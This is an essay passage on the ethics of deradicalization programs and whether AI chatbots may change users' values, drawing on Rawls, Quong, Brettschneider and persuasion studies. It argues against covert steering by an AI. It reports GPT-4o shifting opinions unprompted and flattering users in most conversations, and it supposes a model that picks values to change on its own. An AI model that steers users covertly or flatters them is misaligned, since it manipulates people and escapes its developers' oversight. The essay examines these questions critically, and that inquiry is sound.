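Appeals will matter more if companies start sharing information about users. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) recommends channels for AI developers and social media platforms to exchange warning signs. Such a channel might have connected Van Rootselaar's bans from Roblox and ChatGPT. But it could also spread one company's mistake to all the others, and a user who got the first company to correct its records would still have to find out who else had a copy.

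## What the accepted programs share: consent, openness and the prevention of harm

An AI company that wanted to change its extremist users' minds could point out that governments already run programs with that aim. This would be a good defense only if people accept those programs for reasons that also apply to the company.

### Who accepts these programs

Many governments support these programs. *Combating the Terrorist Stigma* reports that the UN Security Council is among the bodies that have urged governments to rehabilitate terrorist offenders since 2014. The Council of the European Union recommended deradicalization or disengagement programs the same year (Lobato, Rodriguez Lopez and colleagues, 2022). British governments led by different parties have kept Prevent running since 2003. In the United States, support has depended more on who is president, as the canceled grants to Life After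 Hate and other groups show.

Public opinion is less clear. Lobato and colleagues say that public support is probably the most neglected of the controversial questions about these programs, although a former terrorist can't easily rejoin a community that won't accept him. Altier (2023), in *Fear, Bias, and Public Support for Prisoner Reentry Programs*, surveyed 1,021 American adults and found less support for rehabilitation after release when the offenders were terrorists. Revkin and Kao (2022), in *Reintegrating Islamic State “Collaborators” in Iraq*, asked Iraqis about imaginary civilians who had cooked or cleaned for Islamic State or married its fighters, and found that even a 15-year prison sentence didn't make people more willing to accept them back.

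Telling people that an offender has completed rehabilitation can help a little. *Combating the Terrorist Stigma* found that it increased supportive behavior on one measure and reduced stigmatizing behavior on another. But support can also disappear quickly, and Counter Terror Business' *Selling de-radicalisation to the public* mentions the backlash that follows when an offender commits another crime.

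These surveys mostly ask whether people want to help former terrorists or have them as neighbors, so they can't show whether people think changing someone's values is legitimate. A person might say no because he thinks former terrorists belong in prison, even if he has no objection to changing their beliefs, or yes because he wants the state to change their beliefs by any means available.

The communities that reject official programs don't necessarily object to changing minds either. In Dewsbury, a town in northern England, a Muslim community group called Engage runs its own program for young people at risk of radicalization. It offers mentors, football tournaments, help with job applications and discussions of how Islam fits with liberal democracy. Badano and Nuti (2019) say in *The limits of conjecture* that Muslim groups in Britain have tended to do this work without official support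 because so many people resent and distrust Prevent. (The survey of British Muslims that Anderson cites suggests the distrust is less widespread than this.) Engage's organizers want some of the same changes in young people as the Home Office does, but they disagree with it about who should try to bring them about and how.

The claim that people accept deradicalization is therefore too broad. Governments accept it, and the public seems to tolerate it reluctantly, at least for offenders who take part willingly. There is little evidence that people approve of changing the beliefs of someone who hasn't asked for it. Even if they did, their approval wouldn't show that it is right, because majorities have often approved of mistreating unpopular minorities.

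### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases, including a tool that ThroughLine has only proposed.

| Case | Who starts it | Can he refuse without penalty? | Does he know who is behind it and why? | What it targets | Means | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIT-Deutschland | The extremist | Yes, but he loses EXIT's help | Yes | Violence and opinion | Counseling, protection | The organization and its funders |
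| Aarhus | Someone who reports him | Apparently yes | Apparently yes | Mainly violence | Mentoring, help with work and housing | The city and the police |
| Prevent and Channel | Someone who reports him | Yes, but the police may stay involved | Only once officials offer support | Violence and some lawful opinion | Mentoring, therapy, ordinary services | The Home Office, with outside audits |
| Redirect Method | The organizers, after a search | Yes | Often not | Interest in extremist material | Ads and videos | The organizers and their funders |
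| Debunking experiments | Researchers, with volunteers | Yes | Not always at first | Conspiracy beliefs | Evidence and argument | The researchers |
| ThroughLine's proposed tool | Software that flags a user | Undecided | Undecided | Signs of extremism | Referrals, a chatbot | Probably the AI company |
| RICU's hidden campaigns | The Home Office | He can ignore them | No | Violence, identity and opinion | Films, websites, leaflets | The Home Office, mostly in secret |
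| Saudi centers | The state | Often not | Partly | Violence, religious belief, some peaceful dissent | Detention, religious counseling, benefits | The Interior Ministry |
| Xinjiang camps | The state | No | Partly | Religion and culture as well as violence | Detention, political lessons, abuse | No independent body |

EXIT openly tries to change people's opinions and few people mind, so that aim can't be what makes a program unacceptable. Nor can approaching people uninvited, since Aarhus offers mentors to people who never asked for one. Unlike both programs, the Saudi centers and the Xinjiang camps hold people who can't safely say no. RICU's leaflets were easy to throw away, but readers didn't know whose they were.

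In the cases people accept most readily, the person can refuse and knows roughly who is trying to change them and why. The Redirect Method is a partial exception because its ads are vague. People seem to tolerate this, perhaps because an ad is a small intrusion or because hardly anyone has heard of the ads.

The effect of accountability is harder to isolate in these nine cases, because the least accountable programs are also secret or coercive. A parliamentary committee supported RICU's work, but critics still objected when they learned about it. Proven success doesn't distinguish the accepted programs from the rejected ones, because almost none of the programs has been shown to work.

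### Consent

Consent explains why EXIT is acceptable. A neo-Nazi who writes in and agrees to counseling has allowed a counselor to challenge his beliefs, and he can stop whenever he likes. A counselor could also help someone who wanted to leave a peaceful commune or stop envying his brother, without having to show that he was dangerous.

But consent can't justify an intervention the person didn't request. Channel asks a person to consent to a mentor only after officials have discussed his records. Someone who searches for a neo-Nazi song hasn't agreed to let anyone choose videos to change his views, and RICU's readers couldn't agree to a government campaign they didn't know about.

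Claiming that a person would have agreed if he had been thinking clearly is a poor substitute for his consent, because any ministry could say the same about the Catholics or atheists it wanted to convert. Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, objects to this kind of reasoning in Marshall's interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*. He calls an act paternalistic if it aims to benefit someone and rests partly on a low opinion of his ability to decide well for himself. Quong thinks it is usually wrong to treat competent adults this way, though strong enough reasons can outweigh the objection. The objection doesn't apply to young children, so a worried parent of a young child has more room to intervene than a ministry that thinks a 30-year-old's ideas are foolish.

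### How much harm is enough

Preventing harm can justify some actions that nobody agreed to, such as stopping the 15-year-old in Channel from traveling to join an extremist group. But this justification needs a threshold based on how likely, serious and close the harm is.

Setting the threshold by multiplying the likelihood of harm by its seriousness would justify too much compulsion. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people with some extremist opinion will commit an attack, that each attack kills five people, and that compulsory counseling would prevent half of the attacks. Forcing everyone with the opinion to attend would then save one life for every 400 people who attended. Many governments spend a lot to save a life, so an official who considered only this calculation might make them all attend. But 999 of every 1,000 would be forced to attend because of what someone else was going to do. Similar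 arithmetic could justify compulsory counseling for young men in general, since they commit a large share of violent crime.

So compulsion needs evidence about the individual beyond his membership of a group with a raised risk. A boy who admits that he took a knife to school to stab someone has supplied that evidence, but one who shares a political opinion with a murderer hasn't.

How close someone is to committing violence matters because people can change their minds. Someone who admires a violent preacher would still have to accept using violence himself, choose a target, get a weapon and carry out the attack. If he had a 1 in 10 chance of taking each step, he would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking anyone. Once he had chosen a target, the chance would be 1 in 100. The police can often wait for evidence such as a chosen target, because each step gives them another chance to notice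 him. Waiting is riskier when the harm would be enormous or when the last steps are quick, as when an attacker needs only a kitchen knife.

The threshold should also rise with the burden on the person. A vague sign of interest is enough to justify showing someone an ad for a counseling service. Collecting his medical records without asking requires a more specific reason, and detaining him requires much more. Even then, preventing the harm justifies only what is needed to prevent it. The travel restriction kept the 15-year-old at home whether or not he still admired the group, so the danger of the trip couldn't by itself justify forcing him to change his mind.

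### Arguing for equal citizenship

A democracy might also claim to be defending itself against people who would use its freedoms to abolish it. In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, Brettschneider argues that the state can do this without coercing belief if it protects a hate group's right to express its views and publicly tells the group's members why those views are wrong.

Brettschneider argues that the state protects racist opinions because it has to treat all citizens as free and equal, which includes letting them make up their own minds about politics. But racists reject equal citizenship, so if the state protects their speech and says nothing more, people may think that it approves of racism or doesn't care. He adds that citizens are entitled to know the law, which is why secret laws are illegitimate, and argues that they should also know the reasons for their rights. He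 uses the term "democratic persuasion" for explaining these reasons and trying to win people over to them. Fox (2016) mentions Martin Luther King Day and Black History Month as two of Brettschneider's examples.

Brettschneider sets two limits. The state may not violate basic rights or threaten punishment to stop people from holding or expressing a view, and it may challenge only views that are hostile to equal citizenship or that nobody could plausibly reconcile with it. It should condemn the Ku Klux Klan, but not people who oppose affirmative action, because they may sincerely believe that equal treatment requires ignoring race. It also should not correct a man who never pays when he dines with a friend, even though he may be a poor friend.

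Brettschneider's argument justifies campaigns that a government runs openly against racism, even if it can't show that racists will hurt anyone. It does very little to justify RICU's work, because Brettschneider wants the state to publicize its reasons, and a state that hides behind a youth club or a fake news company isn't doing that. His second limit would also rule out much of RICU's promotion of "a reconciled British Muslim identity", since someone can feel more Muslim than British and still accept everyone else as an equal citizen.

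In *State Speech as a Response to Hate Speech*, Billingham agrees that a state may answer real hate speech, but he doubts that these limits work. Brettschneider would let the state withdraw tax benefits from groups that oppose equal citizenship, and says this isn't coercion because the groups can keep their views if they give up the money. Billingham replies that a parking fine works the same way, since drivers can park where they like if they pay, but the fine is still meant to make them park somewhere else.

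Billingham also thinks the category of hostile views is too vague. The Christian Legal Society, an American student group, required members to renounce sex outside a marriage between a man and a woman. Brettschneider thinks this denies gay citizens equal status, so a public university may refuse to recognize the group. The group's defenders say that it judged conduct and applied the same rule to heterosexuals. Their argument may be wrong, but it isn't absurd. Brettschneider is more cautious about the Catholic Church's refusal to ordain women. He would also dismiss a schoolteacher who belonged to the Klan, even if she never mentioned it in class. Billingham fears that similar reasoning could lead to the dismissal of people who believe in traditional roles for husbands and wives. About 15 percent of American employees and 16 percent of British ones worked in the public sector in 2015, so losing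 access to these jobs would be a serious penalty for an opinion.

The central idea is still defensible despite Billingham's criticisms if the state only speaks, and speaks only against views that deny some citizens basic rights, such as the right to vote. The criticisms do count against using grants and jobs to persuade people. Britain's 2024 definition of extremism raises the same concern, because a group can lose a grant for ideas that are legal.

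### Rawls and Quong on unreasonable people

The American political philosopher John Rawls asked how people who disagree about religion and morality can live under the same institutions and regard them as fair. He called people reasonable if they want to cooperate with others on fair terms, as free and equal persons, and accept that well-meaning people will go on disagreeing about the deepest questions. He thought every society would also include people who reject these ideas, and that it would have to contain their doctrines "like war and disease".

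The comparison is alarming because doctors don't owe a virus any respect. Rawls never explained what containment would involve, but he left little room for force. Pennanen writes in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that Rawls would restrict political speech only in a constitutional emergency. Rawls thought such restrictions always suspended democracy at least partly, even if the speech called for revolution. It is hard to see how he could have approved of imprisoning or monitoring peaceful critics in ordinary times.

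Quong would let the state act earlier. He says people who reject the equality of citizens have the same entitlements as everyone else, but no protected right to act on that rejection. So neo-Nazis have no such right to march through a town claiming that other citizens are inferior. But he warns that the state shouldn't necessarily stop the march, because there are strong practical reasons to distrust officials who use force against a minority's speech. On this view, the neo-Nazis in Wunsiedel weren't entitled to their march, but it may still have been wise to let them walk and make them raise money for EXIT.

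Pennanen reports several objections to acting early. Officials may not be able to tell whether a threat is real. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that many people who respect their fellow citizens hold doctrines, including major religions, that don't meet Rawls's demanding theoretical standards for being reasonable. If the state keeps extremists out of public debate, they may talk only to each other and become more extreme. Prevent carries a similar risk if pupils stop voicing their opinions in class.

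Quong's argument is about what people do, so it doesn't justify the state in changing what they think. In the same interview he imagines a government that hypnotizes people so they never consider making bad choices about their own lives, such as watching terrible films. He calls this profoundly illiberal, even though nobody would be punished. Extremism is different because it can hurt other people, but his example suggests that a painless change of mind can be objectionable even when the new opinion is better.

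### Badano and Nuti on counter-radicalization

Badano and Nuti apply Rawls's ideas to programs for Muslims at risk of radicalization. Rawls used the term "conjecture" for arguing from another person's beliefs without sharing them. For example, a secular official might try to show a devout Muslim that the Qur'an allows him to be loyal to a democracy. Rawls insisted that when we argue this way, we "must openly explain our intentions". A counselor who posed as an independent scholar while working for a ministry would violate this requirement.

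Badano and Nuti doubt that conjecture would persuade many people, even when it is honest. The speaker would need to know Islamic law and scripture well, and also what the particular listener believes. Politicians and ordinary citizens rarely know enough about the religion, and academics don't know the listener, which leaves mostly local imams. The argument also has several steps, and honest people can disagree at each one. If a listener had a 70 percent chance of accepting each of three steps, the chance of his accepting all three would be only 34 percent.

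They also attribute radicalization mainly to discrimination, poor prospects and isolation rather than to religious doctrine. They prefer programs like the one in Aarhus, where a mentor can be a role model and give practical help. Another example they give is the Belgian city of Mechelen, which involves residents in local government and runs after-school activities for vulnerable children. None of its residents had left to fight abroad, although Belgium had one of Europe's highest numbers of jihadist fighters. That is encouraging, but as with departures from Aarhus, one city's figures are weak evidence.

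Their view of the causes weakens the argument that religious re-education is justified because it prevents harm. If a prisoner's reading of the Qur'an contributed little to his violence, correcting it will do little to prevent more, and the state has no safety reason to insist on it. They may underrate the role of ideas in some cases, such as that of Harbi Ali, who was drawn to Islamic State's theology before he murdered a member of Parliament. But nobody has shown that religious lessons reduce violence, and a government that wants to compel prisoners to take them has to show this.

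In their later book *Politicizing Political Liberalism* (2024), Badano and Nuti match the response to the size of the threat. Schools may teach democratic values at any time. If democratic institutions start to weaken, ordinary citizens, party members and city governments should push back without force. The state may use legal repression only when those institutions are in real danger. They give people outside central government a large role because extremists may come to control some of the government. That is a good reason to be wary of leaving deradicalization entirely to a ministry, since the next election could put it under people with very different ideas about who needs deradicalizing.

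This scheme works better for movements than for individuals. A popular party that wants to abolish elections could endanger democracy without hurting anyone first, so democratic self-defense may justify answering its ideas in public. A lonely teenager with a bomb can kill many people but won't overthrow the government, so stopping him depends on the ordinary duty to protect people from violence.

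### When argument needs a justification

Mill's harm principle restricts compulsion but not persuasion, so harm is hard to use as a limit on programs that change people's values. A program that uses only open argument doesn't have to prevent harm to be justified. For example, a stranger may tell a Catholic that there is no God without first showing that Catholics are dangerous.

Suppose instead that a ministry uses school and medical records to find 500 recently bereaved Catholics. It sends each of them a trained counselor, who says openly that the ministry would like them to give up their religion and gives good arguments for doing so. Anyone can refuse to talk. Nobody has coerced or lied to them, but most people would find the program outrageous.

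One problem with it is the profiling. The ministry has used private information to find people at a weak moment, and they had no chance to object to this before someone came to their door. A poster with the same arguments would be much less intrusive. Searching someone's records is an exercise of power over them, so it needs its own justification even if the conversation that follows is entirely free.

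It also matters that the visitor works for the state. Pennanen cites Nussbaum's point that a message changes when the government sends it, because the government has so much control over people's opportunities. A Catholic who depends on a state pension may listen more politely than he wants to. Citizens of all religions also pay for the counselor. Brettschneider's second limit helps here because the equal citizenship that the state defends, unlike atheism, is something it owes to Catholics and atheists alike.

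The program would be even worse if the counselor pretended to be a fellow parishioner. Concealment makes it harder for the listener to judge what he hears, and RICU's campaigns show how much can be hidden from an audience. Deceiving someone can occasionally be right, for instance to find out where he has hidden a bomb, but only to prevent a serious and fairly immediate harm.

One side may also be much better at arguing than the other. Mill could defend free argument partly because listeners can usually answer back, ask a friend or hear from the other side. A bereaved man has less protection when he faces a professional who has rehearsed answers to every objection, and so does a 15-year-old talking to a specialist in ideology. Unequal skill doesn't make persuasion wrong, since we accept that people can hire good lawyers. It is more worrying when the skilled side also chooses whom to approach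 and can reach thousands of people without anyone presenting the opposing case.

So the harm principle should apply to these parts of a program, but not to the argument itself. A teacher can disagree with a pupil in class without showing a risk of harm, but Channel needs to show one before it searches the pupil's records.

### Views linked to distant harms

A determined official can connect almost any opinion to some harm. Opposition to immigration can encourage hatred of immigrants, and someone who hates them may attack one. A campaigner who thinks killing animals is murder may come to sympathize with people who burn down laboratories. In Xinjiang, officials treated giving up alcohol as a sign of extremism. Some of these links are real, since terrorists hold ordinary opinions before violent ones. But if a distant link is enough to justify intervention, the harm principle no longer limits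 governments and gives them a respectable reason to go after whatever they dislike.

Billingham distinguishes endorsing inequality from making people less equal. A church that won't ordain women may express a low opinion of them, but they can still vote, own property and run for office. In the same way, somebody can approve of a past bombing without making another one more likely. An official who wants to intervene should have to show that the opinion would lead to harm, not just that it is offensive.

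The best reply to the objection is to require evidence about the person and to count only harm that is reasonably close. An official could cite a threat, a weapon or a plan, but not the possibility that the person might meet somebody who later persuades him to do something terrible. She should also apply the same standard to people whose opinions she shares. Suppose a minister wants to send mentors to opponents of immigration because 1 in 1,000 of them may become violent. If she would object to the next government doing the same to environmentalists who posed the same risk, the risk isn't her real reason.

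Someone other than the minister, who will probably find her own evidence convincing, has to apply this standard. It could be a court or an independent panel. The standard would also miss some attackers, because a few people give no sign beyond their opinions until it is too late. That is a real drawback, though programs that target more people have missed attackers too.

The standard is hardest to uphold when the possible harm is enormous. Imagine a virologist who works with dangerous pathogens and sincerely believes that humanity should die out. He has made no threats and may never act on his belief, but few people would want to wait for more evidence. His employer could revoke his laboratory access immediately. This would protect everyone much more reliably than trying to change his mind, and he could keep his beliefs.

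## Whether the justification covers AI that targets other disfavored values

Most people are glad when a mentor talks a teenager out of neo-Nazism. Somebody designing an AI system might reason that it could do similar good elsewhere, for instance by making its users kinder to animals or less contemptuous of women. The argument goes like this:

1. It is acceptable for deradicalization programs to change people's values.
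2. These programs change values gently and for the better.
3. An AI system could change other bad values gently and for the better.
4. So it would be acceptable for an AI system to do so.

The conclusion follows only if gentleness and good results are what make deradicalization acceptable, and these usually aren't enough to justify an action. A dentist may pull a patient's bad tooth, but a neighbor with the same skill may not pull it while the patient is asleep, even if he is just as gentle and the result is just as good.

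### Gentleness and good results

People objected to RICU's Help for Syria campaign because the Home Office had hidden its role, even though the campaign was gentle and mostly gave sensible advice. The imaginary ministry that sends polite counselors to bereaved Catholics also uses gentle methods, but its program would be outrageous even if every convert ended up happier.

EXIT-Deutschland isn't especially gentle. Its counselors can spend years going over what a client believed and what he is guilty of, and a chatbot that agreed with everything he said would be much more pleasant. If a large trial found that the counseling had no effect, donors should probably give their money elsewhere, but EXIT wouldn't have wronged its clients. China would still have wronged the people it held in the Xinjiang camps even if a trial found that the camps had ended extremism for good.

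A gentle program needs less justification than a harsh one, and a program that made people's lives worse would be bad even if everyone in it had signed up. But neither gentleness nor good results can replace consent, openness, or evidence that a particular person is close to hurting somebody.

An argument based on those conditions would still cover some AI systems. If a user tells a chatbot that he has started to despise his brother's religion and would like to stop, the chatbot can acceptably help him, as a counselor can, without anyone first having to decide which values are bad.

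The argument doesn't cover unilateral actors, which choose and carry out an intervention without authorization from the people affected or their representatives. A company would be a unilateral actor if it picked values it disliked and had its chatbot try to change them. It would be worse if the model picked the values itself, because the company might not know about the choice, let alone be able to defend it.

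### Four users

Suppose four people use the same chatbot for everyday tasks, and none has asked it to change their mind. The table applies the same questions to each person.

| What the user says | Is he likely to cause serious harm soon? | Can facts settle the matter? | What could limit the harm without changing his mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He will attack a synagogue on Saturday | Yes | No | Refusing to help, calling the police |
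| Israeli operatives carried out the September 11 attacks | Nothing he has said suggests it | Yes | Nothing needed yet |
| His religion requires wives to obey their husbands | Nothing he has said suggests it | Mostly not | Refusing to help him control anyone, laws against abuse |
| He eats factory-farmed chicken and doesn't care if the birds suffer | Yes, if animal suffering counts | Partly | Animal welfare laws |

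The case for changing a man's mind is strongest when he plans to attack a synagogue, but persuasion is an unreliable way to stop him. Even if a chatbot argues with him and he seems to agree, somebody still has to check that he stays away from the synagogue.

The chatbot would be right to correct the man who repeats the claim about September 11 whether he is dangerous or has only watched one bad video, so it doesn't need to find out which. Debunking chatbots have weakened beliefs like his. But his mistake doesn't entitle the chatbot to try to change his other opinions, such as his view of Israel's government.

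The religious man's opinion is lawful, though his wife or daughters might suffer from it. If he asks how to stop his adult daughter from leaving the house, the chatbot should refuse and tell him that he may be breaking the law. This gives her some protection without requiring the chatbot to decide whether his religion is true. If he asks for help with his tax return, his view of marriage is irrelevant.

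A man who eats factory-farmed chicken is the hardest case for anyone who wants to limit the argument to extremists. The harm he contributes to is lawful, but it is far more certain than the harm from most extremist opinions, because the farms are already running. Mill's principle concerns harm to others, and people disagree about whether animals count. Someone who thinks they do might say that future generations will judge him as we judge people who were indifferent to slavery, and she could be right. She is entitled to publish her argument or build a chatbot that openly argues for it. It is much harder to see why she would be entitled to alter the general-purpose chatbot he uses for recipes so that it slowly makes him feel guilty about eating chicken.

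### Correcting, answering, arguing and steering

A chatbot can influence these people's opinions in several ways, some of which need more justification than others. Correcting a factual error needs very little. Someone who says that Israeli operatives carried out the September 11 attacks is making a claim about what happened, and presumably wants to be right. The main danger is selective correction. If a chatbot corrected every exaggeration about crime by immigrants but none about the benefits of immigration, users would end up with a slanted picture even if each correction were true.

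Answering a question about values is also fairly easy to defend, because the user asked. If the religious man wants to know whether it is wrong for his wife to take a job, the chatbot could explain how people in his own religion disagree and what others think. It could also point out that his wife has an opinion. It shouldn't present a disputed answer as settled or treat his question as permission to bring up his marriage again later.

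The chatbot might go further and argue openly, telling him that there are strong objections to his view and offering to go through them, which he can decline. Mill would let anyone make this offer, and making it once in a relevant conversation does little harm. But a chatbot that repeated it whenever he mentioned his wife would be nagging him, and he might reasonably want help with spreadsheets without having to defend his religion.

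Covert steering is much harder to justify. A chatbot could suggest slightly fewer meat dishes each month, or soften the religious man's sermon a little each time he asked it to fix the grammar. Users might never notice the changes, so they couldn't object to them. The company could easily offer this openly, as a setting called "challenge my opinions" or "help me eat less meat". If it expected hardly anyone to turn the setting on, it would have good reason to think most users didn't want the hidden version either.

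### The case for going further

Someone who wants chatbots to target other values too could point out that violence is only one kind of serious harm. An employer who thinks women can't manage people can hold back hundreds of careers without violence. If preventing harm can justify changing a terrorist's mind, it seems arbitrary to ignore the employer.

This is a good argument for taking non-violent harms seriously, but a weaker one for secretly changing the employer's values, because there are other ways to protect the women. A law against discrimination limits what he does, and its opponents can debate it, vote against it and challenge it in court. He can't oppose his chatbot's influence on his values in any of these ways if he doesn't know about it.

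Another argument is that silence also influences people. A chatbot that gives a chicken recipe without comment presents eating chicken as normal. If it will affect its users' values anyway, its developer might as well choose the better direction.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument some support. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain to rate how far feminism had gone, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Some then had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers either told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far, told it to maintain that feminism hadn't gone far enough, or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

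Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it was assigned that one. When the model had no assigned position, people still moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

The model also argued differently for the two positions. It addressed the stated reasons of 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it when it argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough, but only 25 percent when it argued that feminism had gone too far. In the second case, it also changed the subject and hedged more often.

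So a chatbot can influence opinion even when nobody has asked it to. But the experiment can't show that the model was biased against good arguments. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer. People may also have felt some social pressure to give a pro-feminist answer. The researchers tested one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and asked for opinions only right after the conversation.

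Even if every chatbot has some influence of this kind, that doesn't justify the developer deliberately steering users in a direction it chooses. A teacher can't keep her politics entirely out of a history lesson, but she shouldn't design the lesson to win votes. The developer can measure the unintended influence, try to reduce it, and tell users about what remains.

### How free users are to disagree

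A defender could reply that nobody has to agree with a chatbot. Users can close the window or ask for the other side, and a prisoner in Riyadh cannot, which is an important difference. But people can only resist an influence they notice. In Frantzi's experiment, participants rated the conversations as about equally persuasive whichever position the model took, although their opinions moved by different amounts.

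Flattery may make the influence harder to notice. By the researchers' measure, the model flattered people or avoided really challenging them in at least 87 percent of conversations in every version. This behavior wasn't associated with larger changes of opinion, but it was associated with people feeling that the model agreed with them. A user could therefore feel that the chatbot agreed with him even after it had moved him away from his original view.

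Chatbots are also much harder to argue against than most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far the human persuaders shifted these ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI shifted them.

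| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Extra effect of the AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practicing against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human.

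The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

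In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. So the AI's advantage extended beyond people's stated beliefs to how much they donated.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation about a policy is therefore unlikely to remake anyone's values. The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which many people wouldn't do unpaid. But someone who uses a chatbot every day for years might have thousands of conversations with it, and neither study can show their combined effect.

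Being good at persuading people also doesn't show that an AI system is right. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model argued for or against conspiracy theories, and people's trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation. When the researchers used a model whose safeguards they had removed, trust rose slightly more among the people it misled. A developer who judged a system by how much its users trusted it might conclude that it was doing well even if it was misleading them.

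### One system and very many people

Channel's mentors need approval from a minister, whom voters can remove. Nobody has given an AI company a mandate to improve its users' values. Most users came for help with things like cover letters, and if they object, they can only stop using the product. The company could ask each user for permission, but it would then be running a voluntary service and wouldn't need the analogy with deradicalization programs to justify it.

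The number of people involved also makes mistakes more serious. A thousand mentors have different opinions and prejudices, so they make different mistakes. A boy with a bad mentor may also have a teacher or an uncle who disagrees with him. If a single model talks to hundreds of millions of people, it can repeat the same mistake to all of them, possibly including the teacher and the uncle.

An AI that targets disfavored values would probably make some moral mistakes. If a company had built a chatbot in 1955 to improve people's values, it would very likely have tried to talk gay men into marrying women. The designers would have been sincere, and most of the public would have agreed with them. People changed their minds about this partly because a minority kept a view that respectable people considered harmful. A system good at removing disfavored values could have made that minority smaller.

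Some moral questions are settled. Nobody should have to pretend that slavery might be fine, and a chatbot asked about it shouldn't either. But a developer that wants to change people's values secretly has to be right about which values are bad, and by changing them it loses some of the people who might have shown it that it was wrong.

### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's summary of an earlier version, says the models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and be objective by default.

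OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) comes close to rejecting the argument from analogy. OpenAI wants to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it insists that the user first justify the business ethically. By the same reasoning, the man who wants a chicken recipe should get one without a lecture.

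Nobody can override OpenAI's rules against helping with serious harm, and users under 18 get extra safeguards, but objectivity is only a default that explicit instructions can override. A user may ask for a one-sided essay, and a developer who builds a product on OpenAI's model may give the model a point of view. This is harmless when a church offers a chatbot that openly defends its teachings. OpenAI says that requiring an explicit instruction keeps a change of stance transparent. That is true when the user wrote the instruction, but the user may never see one written by a developer.

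OpenAI has promised never to use system messages (instructions to the model that users don't normally see) to deliberately make its own products, such as ChatGPT, less objective. The promise concerns deliberate instructions, but GPT-4o shifted opinions about feminism without being told to take a side. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec and that training can teach them things the company didn't intend.

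The company has revised the Spec twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the claim about September 11. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the announcement of the October 2026 version, which is organized around five values, including human agency and honesty. That version also adjusted some defaults that the announcement doesn't list, so the exceptions may have changed.

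Frantzi and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models that excessive compliance is "an unfortunate trait at best and a dangerous one at worst". The warning is about a model that gives in too easily to its users, while OpenAI's passage about morality is about a company imposing its own views on them. A chatbot has to avoid both problems. If it always gave in, it couldn't correct the man who blames Israel for September 11. But a model that holds firmly to its values may push them on people who never asked, so it also needs some restraint about when to bring them up.

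### Who decides which values are bad

Any program to remove bad values needs a list of them, and governments disagree about what belongs on it. In September 2025, President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism that contains such a list.

The White House memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025) describes a pattern of violence under the banner of "anti-fascism". It lists several "common threads" behind this violence. They include opposition to America, capitalism and Christianity, support for overthrowing the government, extremism about race, gender and migration, and hostility toward people with "traditional American views" on morality, religion and family.

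The administration's reason is that political violence has risen sharply and that organized campaigns are behind it. It cites the assassination of Charlie Kirk, two attempts on Trump's life, and what it says is an increase of more than 1,000 percent in attacks on immigration officers. It wants a strategy that lets law enforcement "intervene in criminal conspiracies before they result in violent political acts". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) describes the aim as dismantling "all stages of organized political violence".

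The memorandum treats these opinions as motives for violence, though it doesn't make any of them a crime, and directs investigators to look into possible federal crimes. Governments of every kind describe what motivates terrorists, and most would worry about people who want to overthrow the state by force. But the memorandum also tells the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations" that could help officials find potential violence. Anti-capitalism is a poor sign of potential violence, since many peaceful people oppose capitalism. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) objects that the memorandum adds nonprofits and activists to the president's list of enemies within.

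Britain's 2024 definition of extremism includes some ideologies based on intolerance, so an official using it might worry about the religious man in the earlier example if he campaigned to take away women's rights. An American official using the memorandum might instead worry about the people who are hostile to him. A chatbot that took its list of bad values from the government could therefore try to make him more liberal in Britain and his critics more respectful of tradition in the United States.

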